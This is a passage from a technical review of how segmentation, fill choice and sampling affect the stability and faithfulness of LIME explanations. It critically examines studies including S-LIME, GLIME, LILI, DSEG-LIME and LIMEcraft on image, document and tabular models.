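| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| SLIC | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Compact watershed | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Tuning Quickshift's parameters closed about four fifths of the gap between the default and the best method, so the parameters mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Schallner and colleagues tuned all the methods to maximise this score, apparently on the same images they used for testing, so the scores probably overstate how well the methods would do on new images.

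The highest scores are also surprisingly high, because a single superpixel rarely matches a hand-drawn outline to within 2%, let alone on 85 images with almost no variation. The paper defines the Jaccard index only as the similarity of two sets. If the calculation also counted agreement on background pixels, a small superpixel could score well without overlapping the parasite. For example, if the parasite covers 2% of the image and a superpixel of the same size misses it completely, the two still agree on 96% of pixels.

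A human outline also shows where the parasite is, which may not be the area the network uses. If the network relied on a staining artefact next to the parasite, a correct explanation would score badly. The experiment does show that LIME highlights quite different areas of the same image for the same network, depending on the segmentation. Schallner and colleagues do not claim that compact watershed is best in general, and they expect it to do worse on large, uneven features. They dropped a second case study on stressed tobacco plants because the classifier was no better than chance on test images.

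### Segmentation compared with the choice of explanation method

Researchers often compare LIME with other methods that cover parts of an image, and each method usually comes with its own segmentation. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) separated the effect of the segmentation from that of the rest of the method. They split the methods into steps (segmenting, sampling, covering and calculating importance) and tested more than 300 combinations on three networks and 1,000 ImageNet images, which required close to a billion model evaluations. The segmentation was either a 7 × 7 grid or SLIC with 49 centres, so both had about the same number of regions.

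They compute their score, *symmetric relevance gain*, by covering the image in ten steps. Covering the least important pixels first should keep the prediction high for a long time, and covering the most important first should lower it quickly. The score is the difference between the average predictions in the two cases.

They found that the formula for calculating importance had little effect, while segmentation and sampling had a significant effect. With 4,000 or 8,000 random samples, LIME's regression averaged 25.8%, KernelSHAP's averaged 24.0%, and RISE, which scores each region by the average prediction over the samples in which it is visible, averaged 25.6%.

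The close agreement between LIME and RISE follows from the mathematics. Pihlgren and Främling implemented LIME without kernel weights or a ridge penalty, so the large-width formula gives the coefficients that LIME approaches as the number of samples grows. That formula ranks regions by the same average that RISE uses, so with unlimited samples both methods rank the regions identically. The two can still differ, mainly in the regions they use and how the samples cover them.

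The calculation does matter when there are few samples. With 50 random samples, LIME scored 6.8% and RISE 16.0%. LIME's regression estimates 49 coefficients and an intercept, so 50 samples are barely enough to determine it, and it fits the noise almost exactly. RISE only takes averages, so it is less affected.

Pihlgren and Främling also made the fill fade in gradually towards the centre of each region. They used the same soft masks to spread importance across borders, so that a pixel near an edge gets part of its importance from the neighbouring region. This per-pixel version had significantly higher average scores than the usual one, which gives every pixel in a region the same importance. The result is consistent with the shape-detector example, in which a hard border can be badly placed.

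Their score measures how well an explanation identifies influential pixels, and they did not measure stability. But the result matters when comparing methods. If a study runs LIME with Quickshift and a rival method with a grid, the rival may score better because of the grid.

### Stability on scanned documents

*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* measured seed instability under nine different segmentations. It used RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 greyscale scans in 16 categories, and a ResNet-50 trained to classify them. The explanations covered invoices, budgets and forms, three categories that the network often confuses. LIME used a black fill, no ridge penalty and between 100 and 8,000 samples.

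Two of the segmentations were Quickshift and SLIC. Of the other seven, one used the boxes that text-recognition software draws around text, one was a 4 × 4 grid that ignored the content, and five combined the text boxes with a grid over the rest of the page. The study measured R², the Spearman correlation between repeated runs, and two scores for correctness. *Insertion* starts from a masked page and restores regions from most to least important, so a high score is good. *Deletion* removes regions in the same order, so a low score is good.

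| Segmentation | Spearman | R² | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid only | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
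| Text boxes and 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
| Text boxes and 20 × 10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

These values come from the paper's table. The text instead gives a deletion score of 0.389 for the 4 × 4 grid and swaps the deletion scores of Quickshift and SLIC.

The table only weakly supports the paper's explanation that its document-based segmentations are more stable mainly because their regions match the structure of the page. The most stable segmentation is the plain grid, which cuts through words and tables. The least stable document-based version keeps every text box intact but adds a fine grid, and it scores 0.615, well below SLIC.

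The number of regions explains the pattern better. The earlier formulas for equally weighted samples give a rough prediction, and they should apply approximately here because the study's weights, as printed, vary little between samples. Let $V$ be the variance of the model's predictions. The squared coefficients of $d$ regions then add up to $4R^2V$, so each is $4R^2V/d$ on average, while the noise in each coefficient has variance $4(1-R^2)V/n$. If the coefficients average about zero, the correlation between two runs is roughly

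$$\frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{d\,(1-R^2)}{n\,R^2}}$$

With more regions, each coefficient is smaller but just as noisy. For 1,000 samples the formula gives these correlations:

| Regions | R² = 0.5 | R² = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 300 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

These values cover most of the range in the study without information about what the regions contain. The paper's plots also show stability falling as the number of segments rises, and the paper states that segmentations with more regions need more samples.

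Meaningful regions could still help indirectly by making the model's behaviour closer to linear, which would raise R². Text boxes have a much higher R² than SLIC, but so does the plain grid. Running SLIC with 16 regions, or a grid with as many cells as the page has text boxes, would separate the effect of meaningful regions from the effect of the number of regions.

The insertion and deletion scores are better evidence for text boxes. With text boxes only, insertion is 0.764 and deletion 0.031, both better than the plain grid's 0.589 and 0.126. But part of the gap may arise because LIME can only mask the boxes, so the lines, margins and white space stay visible even on the fully masked page and provide information the network can use before any box returns. When LIME can also mask the rest of the page as a region, insertion falls to 0.179 with the same text boxes.

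Quickshift's poor insertion score of 0.080 casts doubt on its good deletion score of 0.073. The network's confidence seems to collapse as soon as black patches appear in the image, regardless of their order. A comparison with regions removed in random order would show how much of each score depends on the explanation.

### An identification code that SLIC hid

Many RVL-CDIP documents carry an identification code that reveals their category, and earlier studies found that networks often rely on it. The document study tested whether LIME reveals this shortcut. Among 60 images, LIME with text-box segments ranked the code first in 15. With SLIC segments, LIME ranked the code in the top five for only five of those 15. In the other ten, the code's average rank was about 39, and its lowest was 71.

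An auditor who looked at the top five regions under SLIC would therefore have missed the code in 10 of the 15 cases. More samples would probably not have helped much. A SLIC region that contains the code also contains some of its surroundings, and the border between two regions can split the code, which lowers the coefficient of each part.

The comparison somewhat favours text boxes because it starts from the documents on which text boxes ranked the code first. It would miss any documents on which SLIC ranked the code first and text boxes did not. The check also assumes that the network used the code in those 15 documents. Covering only the code and querying the network again would test that assumption with one extra prediction per document.

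According to the paper, SLIC hid the code because its regions were coarse. But a rank of 71 means that SLIC divided the page into at least 71 regions, while the plain grid has only 16. By the same reasoning, the grid would hide a small code even more, despite being the most stable segmentation in the study. The paper doesn't report checking whether it does. A user who chose the segmentation by stability alone would choose the grid and might never see the code.

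### What replaces a superpixel

The fill can determine whether LIME gives a region any importance. For example, if a linear model scores an image by its total brightness, switching off a superpixel with LIME's default fill, the superpixel's mean colour, leaves the total unchanged, so every coefficient is exactly zero. With a black fill, each coefficient is proportional to the brightness that the superpixel contributes. Both are correct limit explanations of the same model, but only the second shows that the model responds to brightness.

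The shape detector behaves similarly. If a bright shape fills most of its superpixel, the superpixel's mean colour is above the detector's threshold, so the detector still returns 1 after LIME covers the shape with that colour. The superpixel's coefficient is therefore 0 with the default fill and 1 with a black fill.

Tan and colleagues tested six fills for masked superpixels on ImageNet photographs: black, white, red, blue, yellow and the superpixel's mean colour. Even with more than 2,000 samples, the average Jaccard index between the top superpixels of two explanations stayed below 0.7. For a single top superpixel, the index for each pair of explanations is either 0 or 1, so the top superpixel differed in more than 30% of the comparisons.

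Some of this disagreement is probably seed instability. In their experiments with the default width and the same fill, the top 20 superpixels from different reruns had a Jaccard index of only about 0.4, because the Euclidean distances they used made the weights extremely small. The 0.7 does not show how much the fill itself contributes without a figure for agreement on the top superpixel between reruns with the same fill.

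*Inpainting Insights* describes a photograph that the network classifies as "band-aid". LIME failed to rank the band-aid first with any of eight simple fills, which included black and various mean and median colours of the superpixel, its neighbours or the image border. LIME has trouble if the fill resembles the original colour, or if the outline of the covered patch reveals what was there.

The paper's remedy is *inpainting*, in which a generative model replaces the covered regions with plausible content, such as skin where the band-aid was. An earlier method, LIME-G, used the inpainting model DeepFill. The new method, LILI, uses a more recent model, LaMa, and can extend each mask by a few pixels. Without the extension, thin edges of an object often remain outside the mask, and LaMa can use them to restore the masked object. In one example, LaMa redrew three rose hips this way.

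| | LIME | LIME-G | LILI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of altered images from real ones (lower is better) | 30.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |
| Kendall's W over ten runs | 0.889 | 0.723 | 0.852 |
| Seconds per explanation | 4.4 | about 9 | about 12 |

LILI's altered images are far more realistic than LIME's, and LILI ranks the band-aid first. But its explanations vary slightly more between runs than LIME's do, even though all ten runs on an image used the same segmentation. LIME-G's explanations vary considerably more.

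The paper suggests that stability is lower because an inpainting model's replacement for a superpixel depends on which other regions are missing, whereas LIME always replaces a given superpixel with the same colour. For example, the model may restore a hidden half of a dog if the other half is visible, but draw grass if both are hidden. The effect of removing one superpixel then depends on which others are removed, which worsens the surrogate's fit and so increases the noise. Extending the masks adds to the problem because neighbouring masks overlap.

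LILI with masks extended by three pixels averaged −1.82 on the paper's measure of explanation quality, compared with −1.63 for LIME. Lower scores are better, and an explanation scores lower when it picks out a small crop that the network can still classify. The difference of 0.19 is small compared with the variation between images, as the middle half of LILI's scores spans about 1.1.

The network reacts to whatever fills a masked segment, whether that is a grey patch or content that an inpainting model predicts is likely, so no fill is neutral. Inpainting is usually closer to what people mean by an object being absent, but it makes the explanation depend on another neural network.

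### Leaving the regions to a segmentation model or to the user

Some methods, such as SLICE and MindfulLIME, keep the usual superpixels but change which superpixels or samples LIME uses. Two others replace the superpixels with regions that people would recognise.

*DSEG-LIME*, which Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, proposed, takes its regions from a large pretrained segmentation model, by default Segment Anything (SAM). It works in five steps:

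1. SAM proposes regions for the whole image. They can overlap, such as a car and its door.
2. DSEG-LIME discards regions smaller than 500 pixels.
3. It arranges the rest in a tree, with the door below the car, according to how much of one region lies inside another.
4. It takes the top level of the tree and assigns any leftover pixels to the nearest region.
5. LIME runs as usual on these regions. If the user wants more detail, DSEG-LIME splits the most important ones into their parts and runs LIME again.

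Knab and colleagues report better results than with conventional segmentations on several quality measures for ImageNet classifiers. Using whole objects as regions also avoids splitting a shape across borders, and having few regions should make the explanations more stable.

The surrogate uses only the regions from SAM, so the explanation still depends on the segmentation. Users still have to choose the segmentation model, the minimum size, the depth of the tree, and how many regions to split in the second round. If two regions have similar coefficients, the random seed could also determine which one DSEG-LIME splits, so the features themselves could differ between runs.

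The regions also reflect how people divide up a scene, and a classifier may work differently. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation that seems intuitive to users may not reflect how the model works. The 500-pixel minimum is about 1% of a 224 × 224 pixel image, or a square of about 22 pixels a side, so a small identification code in such an image would fall below the limit and end up inside a neighbouring region.

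In *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021), the user outlines an area of interest or uploads a mask, such as a radiologist's marking of a lesion. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then divides the areas inside and outside the outline separately, so that no superpixel crosses it. The user sets the number of superpixels on each side, and the tool suggests numbers that would make the superpixels about equal in size.

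To test robustness, Hryniewska and colleagues added random noise to ten handwritten digits and compared the explanations before and after. With strong noise, LIMEcraft's explanations changed less than LIME's, even though both used K-means. This is largely because LIMEcraft's design keeps the hand-drawn outline in place, while automatic borders shift with the noise. The test measures sensitivity to input changes and does not cover reruns on an unchanged image.

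In a study with 20 participants, LIMEcraft received higher ratings than LIME on every question. Some of the largest gaps were for how well the superpixel borders fit and for the ability to change the number of superpixels. Participants differed on whether they would use LIMEcraft in future.

LIMEcraft also lets users change the colour, shape or position of the outlined area and query the model again. Recolouring a skin lesion in one image changed the prediction from a common mole (55%) to a benign keratosis (99.8%). Such an edit uses no surrogate or random samples, so it avoids seed instability, but it tests only the change the user chose to make.

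The outline has the same limitation. Two users who draw different outlines can get different explanations of the same prediction. Hryniewska and colleagues also warn that people will not mark elements they do not expect to matter. For example, someone checking an invoice classifier would probably outline the table and the total before thinking of the identification code.

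## Trials of methods that choose the number or kind of samples

Once the user fixes the regions, the fill and the kernel width, the only variation left between runs is seed instability. The user can reduce it without changing those settings by drawing more samples or choosing samples that are more informative for the regression.

### A test at every step of feature selection

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, trained a random forest of 500 trees to tell malignant from benign breast tumours, using data on 569 cases with 30 features each. The forest classified about 95% of the held-out cases correctly. They then ran LIME 100 times on one randomly chosen case, with 1,000 samples and five features per explanation. LIME selected only three features consistently, and the order of those three changed between runs. The other two features varied from run to run.

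In these runs the Lasso chose the features, by way of an algorithm called least angle regression (LARS):

1. LARS starts with every coefficient at zero, so the residual is simply the black box's prediction minus its average.
2. It picks the feature most correlated with the residual and gradually increases that feature's coefficient.
3. As the coefficient grows, the feature's correlation with the residual falls. When another feature draws level, it joins the model, and the coefficients of both now change together.
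4. This continues until the model contains as many features as the user requested.

A different random sample can change which feature joins at any step, and every later step then starts from a different position. S-LIME therefore adds a test each time a feature is about to join. Let $r_t$ be the residual for sample $t$, and let $x_{ta}$ and $x_{tb}$ be the values of the two leading candidates. The score of candidate $a$ is the average product $\hat c_a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t r_t x_{ta}$, with the sign of the feature flipped if necessary to make the score positive. S-LIME accepts the leader only if

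$$\hat c_a - \hat c_b > Z_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{2\hat v}{n}}$$

where $\hat v$ is the variance of $r_t(x_{ta} - x_{tb})$ across the samples and $Z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for $\alpha$ = 5%. The factor of 2 is there because the test asks whether the leader would stay ahead in a new run. Both the current lead and the lead in the new run are noisy, so their variances add up. At $\alpha$ = 5% the lead has to be at least 2.33 of its own standard errors.

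If the lead is too small, S-LIME estimates how many samples would make it large enough:

$$n' = n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_p}\right)^2$$

Here $Z_p$ is the observed lead divided by $\sqrt{2\hat v/n}$. S-LIME then draws $n'$ samples and restarts the selection. If $n'$ exceeds a maximum set by the user, S-LIME draws that maximum number instead and runs the selection one last time without tests.

Zhou and colleagues demonstrate the problem on a model that is exactly linear, $x_1 + 0.75x_2 + 0.7x_3$, with independent, normally distributed features. With 1,000 samples, the Lasso picked $x_3$ before $x_2$ in roughly 20% of runs. The test statistic explains this rate. If the features keep their original scale, the products $r_t(x_{t2} - x_{t3})$ have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of about 1.8 at the second step, so the average lead of $x_2$ has a standard error of 0.057 and $x_3$ comes out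 ahead 19% of the time. In a typical run, S-LIME would increase the sample size to about 7,000.

The Lasso produces the noise in this example. A linear function fits the model perfectly, so an ordinary regression on all three features recovers the coefficients 1, 0.75 and 0.7 exactly from a handful of samples. But at the second LARS step, the residual still contains most of the effect of all three features, and these unexplained effects act as noise when the algorithm compares $x_2$ with $x_3$. A user with this model could stabilise the order of the features without extra queries by fitting them all at once.

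S-LIME tests feature selection along the Lasso path, which is only an option in the official LIME package, according to its documentation. By default, the package selects features by their fit or by their coefficients in a full regression, so most users do not apply the rule that S-LIME tests. Zhou and colleagues point out that a similar test would work for other step-by-step rules, including forward selection.

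### What the additional samples achieved

Zhou and colleagues repeated LIME and S-LIME 20 times on each case and averaged the Jaccard index over all pairs of runs. The index ignores the order of features, which they partly make up for by reporting it separately for the top one, top two and so on up to the top five features. LIME always used 1,000 samples. The sepsis model in the table is a recurrent neural network that reads 24 hourly values of 25 measurements from intensive-care records, so LIME has 600 features to choose from.

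| Model and cases | S-LIME's maximum samples | Top one: LIME | Top one: S-LIME | Top five: LIME | Top five: S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, one tumour | 10,000 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Neural network, one tumour | 10,000 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Support-vector machine, one tumour | 100,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Random forest, 50 tumours | 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
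| Sepsis network, 50 patients | 100,000 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.99 |

S-LIME's gain on the sepsis network was very large. For the random forest on 50 tumours, top-five agreement rose only from 0.80 to 0.84, although S-LIME could use ten times as many samples. Top-four agreement rose from 0.81 to 0.96, so most of the remaining disagreement was about which feature ranked fifth.

For the single tumour in the first row, LIME's top-one score of 0.61 is what a split of 15 runs to 5 between two features would give. S-LIME's 20 runs all agreed on the top feature but still produced two explanations, one with the mean radius in fifth place and the other with "worst concave points". Their Jaccard index of 0.85 corresponds to a split of 14 runs to 6, and tossing a coin between the two features would give about 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute the split to the two features' similar local impact and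 expect a higher maximum number of samples to help.

In such a case S-LIME has usually reached its maximum number of samples and made its last pass without tests. The algorithm as printed returns the five features in the same form whether or not the tests settled the fifth place, so the user cannot tell that they didn't. Reporting the step at which the test failed would require no extra computation and would be more informative than the fifth feature. If two features have exactly equal coefficients, no number of samples would settle their order, and the correct result is a tie.

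The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the test from the effect of using more samples. The package's default for tables is 5,000 samples, five times the number LIME used here. If LIME puts the wrong feature first in a quarter of runs with 1,000 samples, as in the 15-to-5 split, the true lead is about 0.67 standard errors. With 5,000 samples, the lead would be 1.5 standard errors, and the top-one agreement would rise from about 0.6 to 0.88. With 10,000 samples, the agreement would reach 0.97 without any test. Zhou and colleagues did not include the obvious baseline of plain LIME with S-LIME's maximum number of samples.

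S-LIME can do better than a fixed large sample only by stopping early on easy cases. The paper doesn't measure that saving, because it reports the maximum numbers of samples but not how many queries S-LIME actually made. Zhou and colleagues mention that S-LIME could keep its old samples and draw only the missing ones, but the printed algorithm draws a fresh set at every restart, which would take 8,000 queries instead of 7,000 in the three-feature example. Tan and colleagues describe the increase in computation time as substantial.

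An agreement score of 1 does not mean that the order is correct. For a further test, Zhou and colleagues used the function

$$g(x) = 5x_5 + 5.2x_4 + 20(x_3 - 0.05)^2 + 10\sin(\pi x_1 x_2)$$

at the point (0.51, 0.49, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so that the correct local slopes are known. S-LIME scored 1.0 at every position, while LIME dropped to 0.82 for the top two and 0.79 for the top four. The paper gives the expected order as $x_3, x_1, x_2, x_4, x_5$. But the slope for $x_1$ is $10\pi x_2\cos(\pi x_1 x_2)$, or 10.9 at this point, and the slope for $x_2$ is 11.3, so $x_2$ should come before $x_1$. The Jaccard scores would be the same whichever of the two orders S-LIME settled on.

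### A guarantee for the ranking as a whole

S-LIME tests one step at a time and treats the earlier steps as given. If each of five steps has a 5% chance of coming out differently in a new run, the chance that at least one does could be as high as 25%. The test also compares the top candidate only with the second, although the third may be almost as close. Zhou and colleagues describe a correction that adds up the p-values of all the comparisons, but they did not use it in their experiments because it is conservative and they saw no loss without it.

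*Provably Stable Feature Rankings with SHAP and LIME* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) presents a sampling algorithm for LIME that is meant to put the K highest-ranked features all in their proper order with high probability. The algorithm uses ideas from multiple hypothesis testing, the branch of statistics that deals with errors accumulating over many tests.

Such a guarantee requires only about twice as many samples. Allowing each of five places a 1% error keeps the total error to at most 5%. This raises $Z_\alpha$ from 1.645 to 2.326, and the number of samples grows with the square of $Z_\alpha$. The gap between the coefficients matters far more, because halving it quadruples the number of samples.

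The "proper order" can only mean the order in the limit explanation for the chosen settings. A user who narrows the kernel or merges two ranges of a column may get a different ranking with an equally valid guarantee. Zhou and colleagues similarly aim to control only the sampling variance with S-LIME, and leave the choice of parameters and the black box to the practitioner.

### Moving the kernel weight into the sampler

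When the kernel is narrow, LIME uses nearly all its queries on samples that get almost no weight. GLIME, the method of Tan and colleagues, instead draws samples in proportion to their weight and then weights them all equally.

The change leaves the weighted objective the same up to a constant. Let $U$ be the uniform distribution over the $2^d$ on-off patterns, and let $Z = E_U[\pi]$ be the average kernel weight. Multiplying each pattern's probability by its weight and dividing by $Z$ gives a new probability distribution,

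$$\tilde P(z) = \frac{\pi(z)}{2^d Z}$$

and LIME's objective, with coefficients $v$, becomes

$$E_U\big[\pi(z)(f(z) - v^\top z)^2\big] + \lambda\|v\|^2 = Z\left(E_{\tilde P}\big[(f(z) - v^\top z)^2\big] + \frac{\lambda}{Z}\|v\|^2\right)$$

The constant $Z$ does not affect which coefficients are best, so the two sides have the same solution. The kernel weight now determines how often each pattern occurs instead of weighting the squared error.

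Tan and colleagues measure distance by the Euclidean formula. A pattern with $k$ superpixels off then has a squared distance of $k$ from the original and a weight of $\exp(-k/\sigma^2)$. This is a product with a factor of 1 for every superpixel that is on and $e^{-1/\sigma^2}$ for every one that is off. The new distribution therefore treats the superpixels independently, and keeps each one with probability

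$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2}}$$

Tan and colleagues call this version GLIME-Binomial. It replaces LIME's equal chance of keeping or covering each segment with an unequal one. Users can set the probability of keeping a segment directly, which is more natural than setting the kernel width. For example, to get samples with about a tenth of the image covered, they can set the probability to 0.9, which corresponds to σ = 0.67.

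The equivalence requires a ridge penalty of $\lambda/Z$ on the right-hand side. With 50 superpixels and σ = 0.25, $Z$ is about 10⁻¹⁵, so a GLIME run equivalent to a LIME run would need a penalty about 10¹⁵ times LIME's, and its coefficients would be practically zero. Tan and colleagues give the penalty as 1 unless they specify otherwise. GLIME-Binomial and LIME then agree only as the number of samples approaches infinity, where the penalty no longer matters. With a limited number of samples, much of GLIME's advantage comes from avoiding the much larger penalty that equivalence would require.

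### GLIME on ImageNet photographs

Tan and colleagues tested the method on 100 ImageNet photographs, each from a different class, using a pretrained ResNet-18 and a small pretrained Swin Transformer. They ran each method with ten random seeds and compared the top 20 superpixels across runs. With ResNet-18 and a kernel width of σ = 0.25, LIME's Jaccard index was only about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, while GLIME-Binomial gave stable explanations with 200 to 400. LIME's R² was also close to zero at this width, so its surrogate predicted almost the same value for every sample.

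Removing the kernel weights made LIME clearly more stable at σ = 0.25 and 0.5. Removing the ridge penalty instead helped only a little, because the kernel weights were so small that the samples barely determined the regression. At σ = 1 and 5, standard LIME and both variants performed about equally well.

Tan and colleagues therefore seem right that tiny weights destabilised LIME in their experiments. But those weights come from a combination of settings that the official package does not use by default. Tan and colleagues combined Euclidean distance, which Kopper confirms Ribeiro and colleagues recommended for images, with the package's width of 0.25. The package pairs that width with cosine distance, which gives a sample with half its superpixels off a weight of about 0.50.

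With Euclidean distance and 50 superpixels, σ would have to be about 6 to give that sample the same weight. Of the widths Tan and colleagues tested, σ = 5 is therefore closest to the package's default and σ = 0.25 is furthest from it. The table combines their Jaccard indices for GLIME-Binomial with removal rates calculated from their formula for an image with 50 superpixels.

| σ | Chance of removing a superpixel | Average number removed | Top-20 Jaccard, 128 samples | Top-20 Jaccard, 1,024 samples |
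|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0000001 | 0.000006 | 0.952 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.9 | 0.596 | 0.772 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 13 | 0.533 | 0.725 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 24.5 | 0.493 | 0.661 |

At σ = 5 the biased coin is nearly fair, so GLIME-Binomial is almost the same procedure as LIME without weights. Its score of 0.661 with 1,024 samples is therefore a reasonable estimate of the official package's stability at its default settings on such photographs. This is much better than 0.4 but still far from stable. Moving the default cosine weights into the sampler would help very little, because those weights barely reduce precision.

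The benefit of GLIME-Binomial grows quickly as the kernel narrows. With 50 superpixels and Euclidean distance, one GLIME-Binomial sample matches 1.02 LIME samples at σ = 5 and about 16,000 at σ = 1, according to the usual formula for the effective size of a weighted sample. GLIME is therefore valuable for users who want a local explanation of an image, which LIME's own sampler cannot provide.

### Near-perfect agreement on almost constant data

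The best scores in the table, at σ = 0.25, are the most suspect. Tan and colleagues do not calculate how often their formula removes a superpixel at this width. With 128 samples of an image with 50 superpixels, GLIME-Binomial makes 6,400 keep-or-remove decisions, each with a removal probability of about 10⁻⁷, so the expected number of removals in the whole run is 0.0007. More than 999 runs in 1,000 would consist entirely of copies of the original image.

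Such a run provides no information about any superpixel. All the coefficients are equal, so the top 20 depend on how the software breaks ties. Two runs can agree perfectly because both return the same arbitrary list.

The experiments' code may use a different probability, since it builds on the official package, which takes the square root of the kernel. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_timeseries* contains the same square root. If GLIME's sampler includes it, each superpixel's chance of removal is 0.0003, and a run of 128 samples contains about two removals, which would still leave at least 48 of the 50 superpixels untested.

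Neither version quite reproduces the published numbers. Identical data should give a Jaccard index of 1, but Tan and colleagues report 0.952. If removals were very rare, agreement should also fall at first as the number of samples grows, because different runs would test different superpixels by chance, but the published index rises to 0.998. The experiments may therefore have used some other probability. Checking the sampling step in the released code could settle this. Until then, the scores at σ = 0.25 are poor evidence that GLIME reliably finds the important superpixels.

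As σ increased, LIME became more stable, while GLIME-Binomial became less stable. GLIME-Binomial's result would be expected if narrow sampling produces images so similar that the network's behaviour is nearly linear or nearly constant. A user who picked σ by GLIME's stability alone would choose the smallest σ, where the samples contain the least information.

A second version, GLIME-Gauss, adds normally distributed noise to the input instead of removing superpixels. Its Jaccard index was between 0.87 and 0.92 at every width and sample size in the comparison. But it converges to something else. By the same integration by parts that applied to the function $x\sin x + 10$, its limit explanation is the average gradient of the model over the noisy inputs,

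$$E_{\epsilon\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[\nabla f(x+\epsilon)\big]$$

which is also the result of SmoothGrad, an existing method for networks whose gradients are available. GLIME-Gauss needs no fill, so it avoids one of LIME's arbitrary settings. On the other hand, it describes how the prediction responds to small disturbances of the image, and a user who wants to know what happens when an object disappears needs LIME or GLIME-Binomial.

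For tables the evidence for an advantage is slight, since Khadka and colleagues found GLIME hardly more stable than LIME.

### Upper bounds and the claim of exponential speed

Tan and colleagues state that GLIME-Binomial "converges exponentially faster than LIME", based on two theorems about how many samples are enough to bring the coefficients within $\epsilon$ of their limit with probability $1-\delta$. The LIME result appears twice in the paper, with different exponents. Ignoring constants, the numbers of samples are as follows.

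| Method | Sufficient number of samples |
|---|---|
| LIME, main text | $\epsilon^{-2}\, d^9\, 2^{8d}\, e^{8/\sigma^2} \log(4d/\delta)$ |
| LIME, appendix | $\epsilon^{-2}\, d^5\, 2^{4d}\, e^{4/\sigma^2} \log(4d/\delta)$ |
| GLIME-Binomial | $\epsilon^{-2}\, d^5\, e^{4/\sigma^2} \log(4d/\delta)$ |

The proof in the appendix leads to the smaller exponents. With these exponents, the dependence on σ is the same for both methods, and the only difference is the factor $2^{4d}$, which is about 10⁶⁰ for 50 superpixels.

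Each theorem gives a sufficient number of samples, not the minimum, so the ratio between them doesn't show how many more samples LIME needs. When σ is very large, for example, all weights equal 1 and GLIME-Binomial keeps or removes each segment with equal probability, so the two methods sample from the same distribution and fit the same regression. The number given for LIME is still $2^{4d}$ times as large. At that width, the entire gap comes from the proof, which replaces certain average weights with a lower bound of $1/2^d$ even when their true value is close to one half or one quarter.

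At a narrow width with Euclidean distance, LIME's disadvantage does grow exponentially with the number of superpixels, as the figure of 16,000 for σ = 1 illustrates. The claim is therefore true in a range of settings, though the effective sample size supports it better than the theorems do. Tan and colleagues also point to the logarithmic axis in their plot of stability against sample size. A fixed horizontal gap between two curves on that axis means a fixed ratio of sample sizes, so the plot supports a large speed-up at each width but doesn't show that the speed-up grows exponentially with any variable.

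### Ratings by ten people

Tan and colleagues ran two studies, each with ten participants, who rated explanations from LIME and GLIME on a scale from 1 to 5. For images the network classified correctly, participants rated how well the explanation matched their own understanding. For misclassified images, they rated how much it helped them see why the network was wrong.

| | LIME | GLIME | Images on which GLIME scored higher |
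|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 2.96 | 3.37 | 7 of 10 |
| Incorrect predictions | 2.33 | 3.42 | 10 of 10 |

The difference for incorrect predictions is large and consistent. But if LIME ran with the same settings as in the stability tests, the participants compared GLIME with explanations whose coefficients were close to zero. A comparison using the package's default settings would be more useful to most readers.

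The ratings also measure agreement with human intuition, which an explanation can match without reflecting what the network used. In the first study especially, a participant who sees a correctly classified dog will probably prefer an explanation that highlights the dog, whatever the network used. In the second study, people rated how helpful an explanation seemed, but nobody checked whether the error they inferred from it was the real one. A simple check would have been to cover the highlighted region and see whether the wrong prediction went away.

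The later paper *A Faithful and Stable Explanation Method for Image Classification* lists GLIME-Binomial among the methods that only partly solve LIME's problems. It proposes a version that uses concept-based features instead of superpixels.

### Planning the samples instead of drawing them

*Green LIME* (2025) applies optimal design of experiments to LIME for tabular data. In optimal design, statisticians choose which combinations of treatments to test, rather than picking them at random, so that their estimates are as precise as possible for a given number of trials. The aim is to reduce the number of queries to the black box and therefore the computing effort.

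In the ideal design for on-off features with equal weights, each feature is on in half the samples, and all four combinations of each pair of features occur equally often. If the surrogate's errors behave like independent noise with standard deviation $s$, this design gives every coefficient a standard error of exactly $2s/\sqrt{n}$. Random samples are balanced only on average, so with $d$ features the variance of each coefficient is larger by a factor of roughly $n/(n-d-2)$.

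With 50 features and 1,000 samples, this factor is about 1.05, so perfect balance would save only one query in twenty. With 100 samples it is about 2.1, and a planned design needs fewer than half as many queries for the same precision. Planning therefore helps mainly when each query takes a lot of time or money and the number of samples is not much larger than the number of features.

Choosing where to sample could reduce the number of samples by more when numerical columns are not divided into ranges. Putting half the samples at each end of an interval gives the most precise estimate of a straight line's slope. Spreading them evenly gives three times the variance, so sampling at the ends needs only a third as many samples for the same precision.

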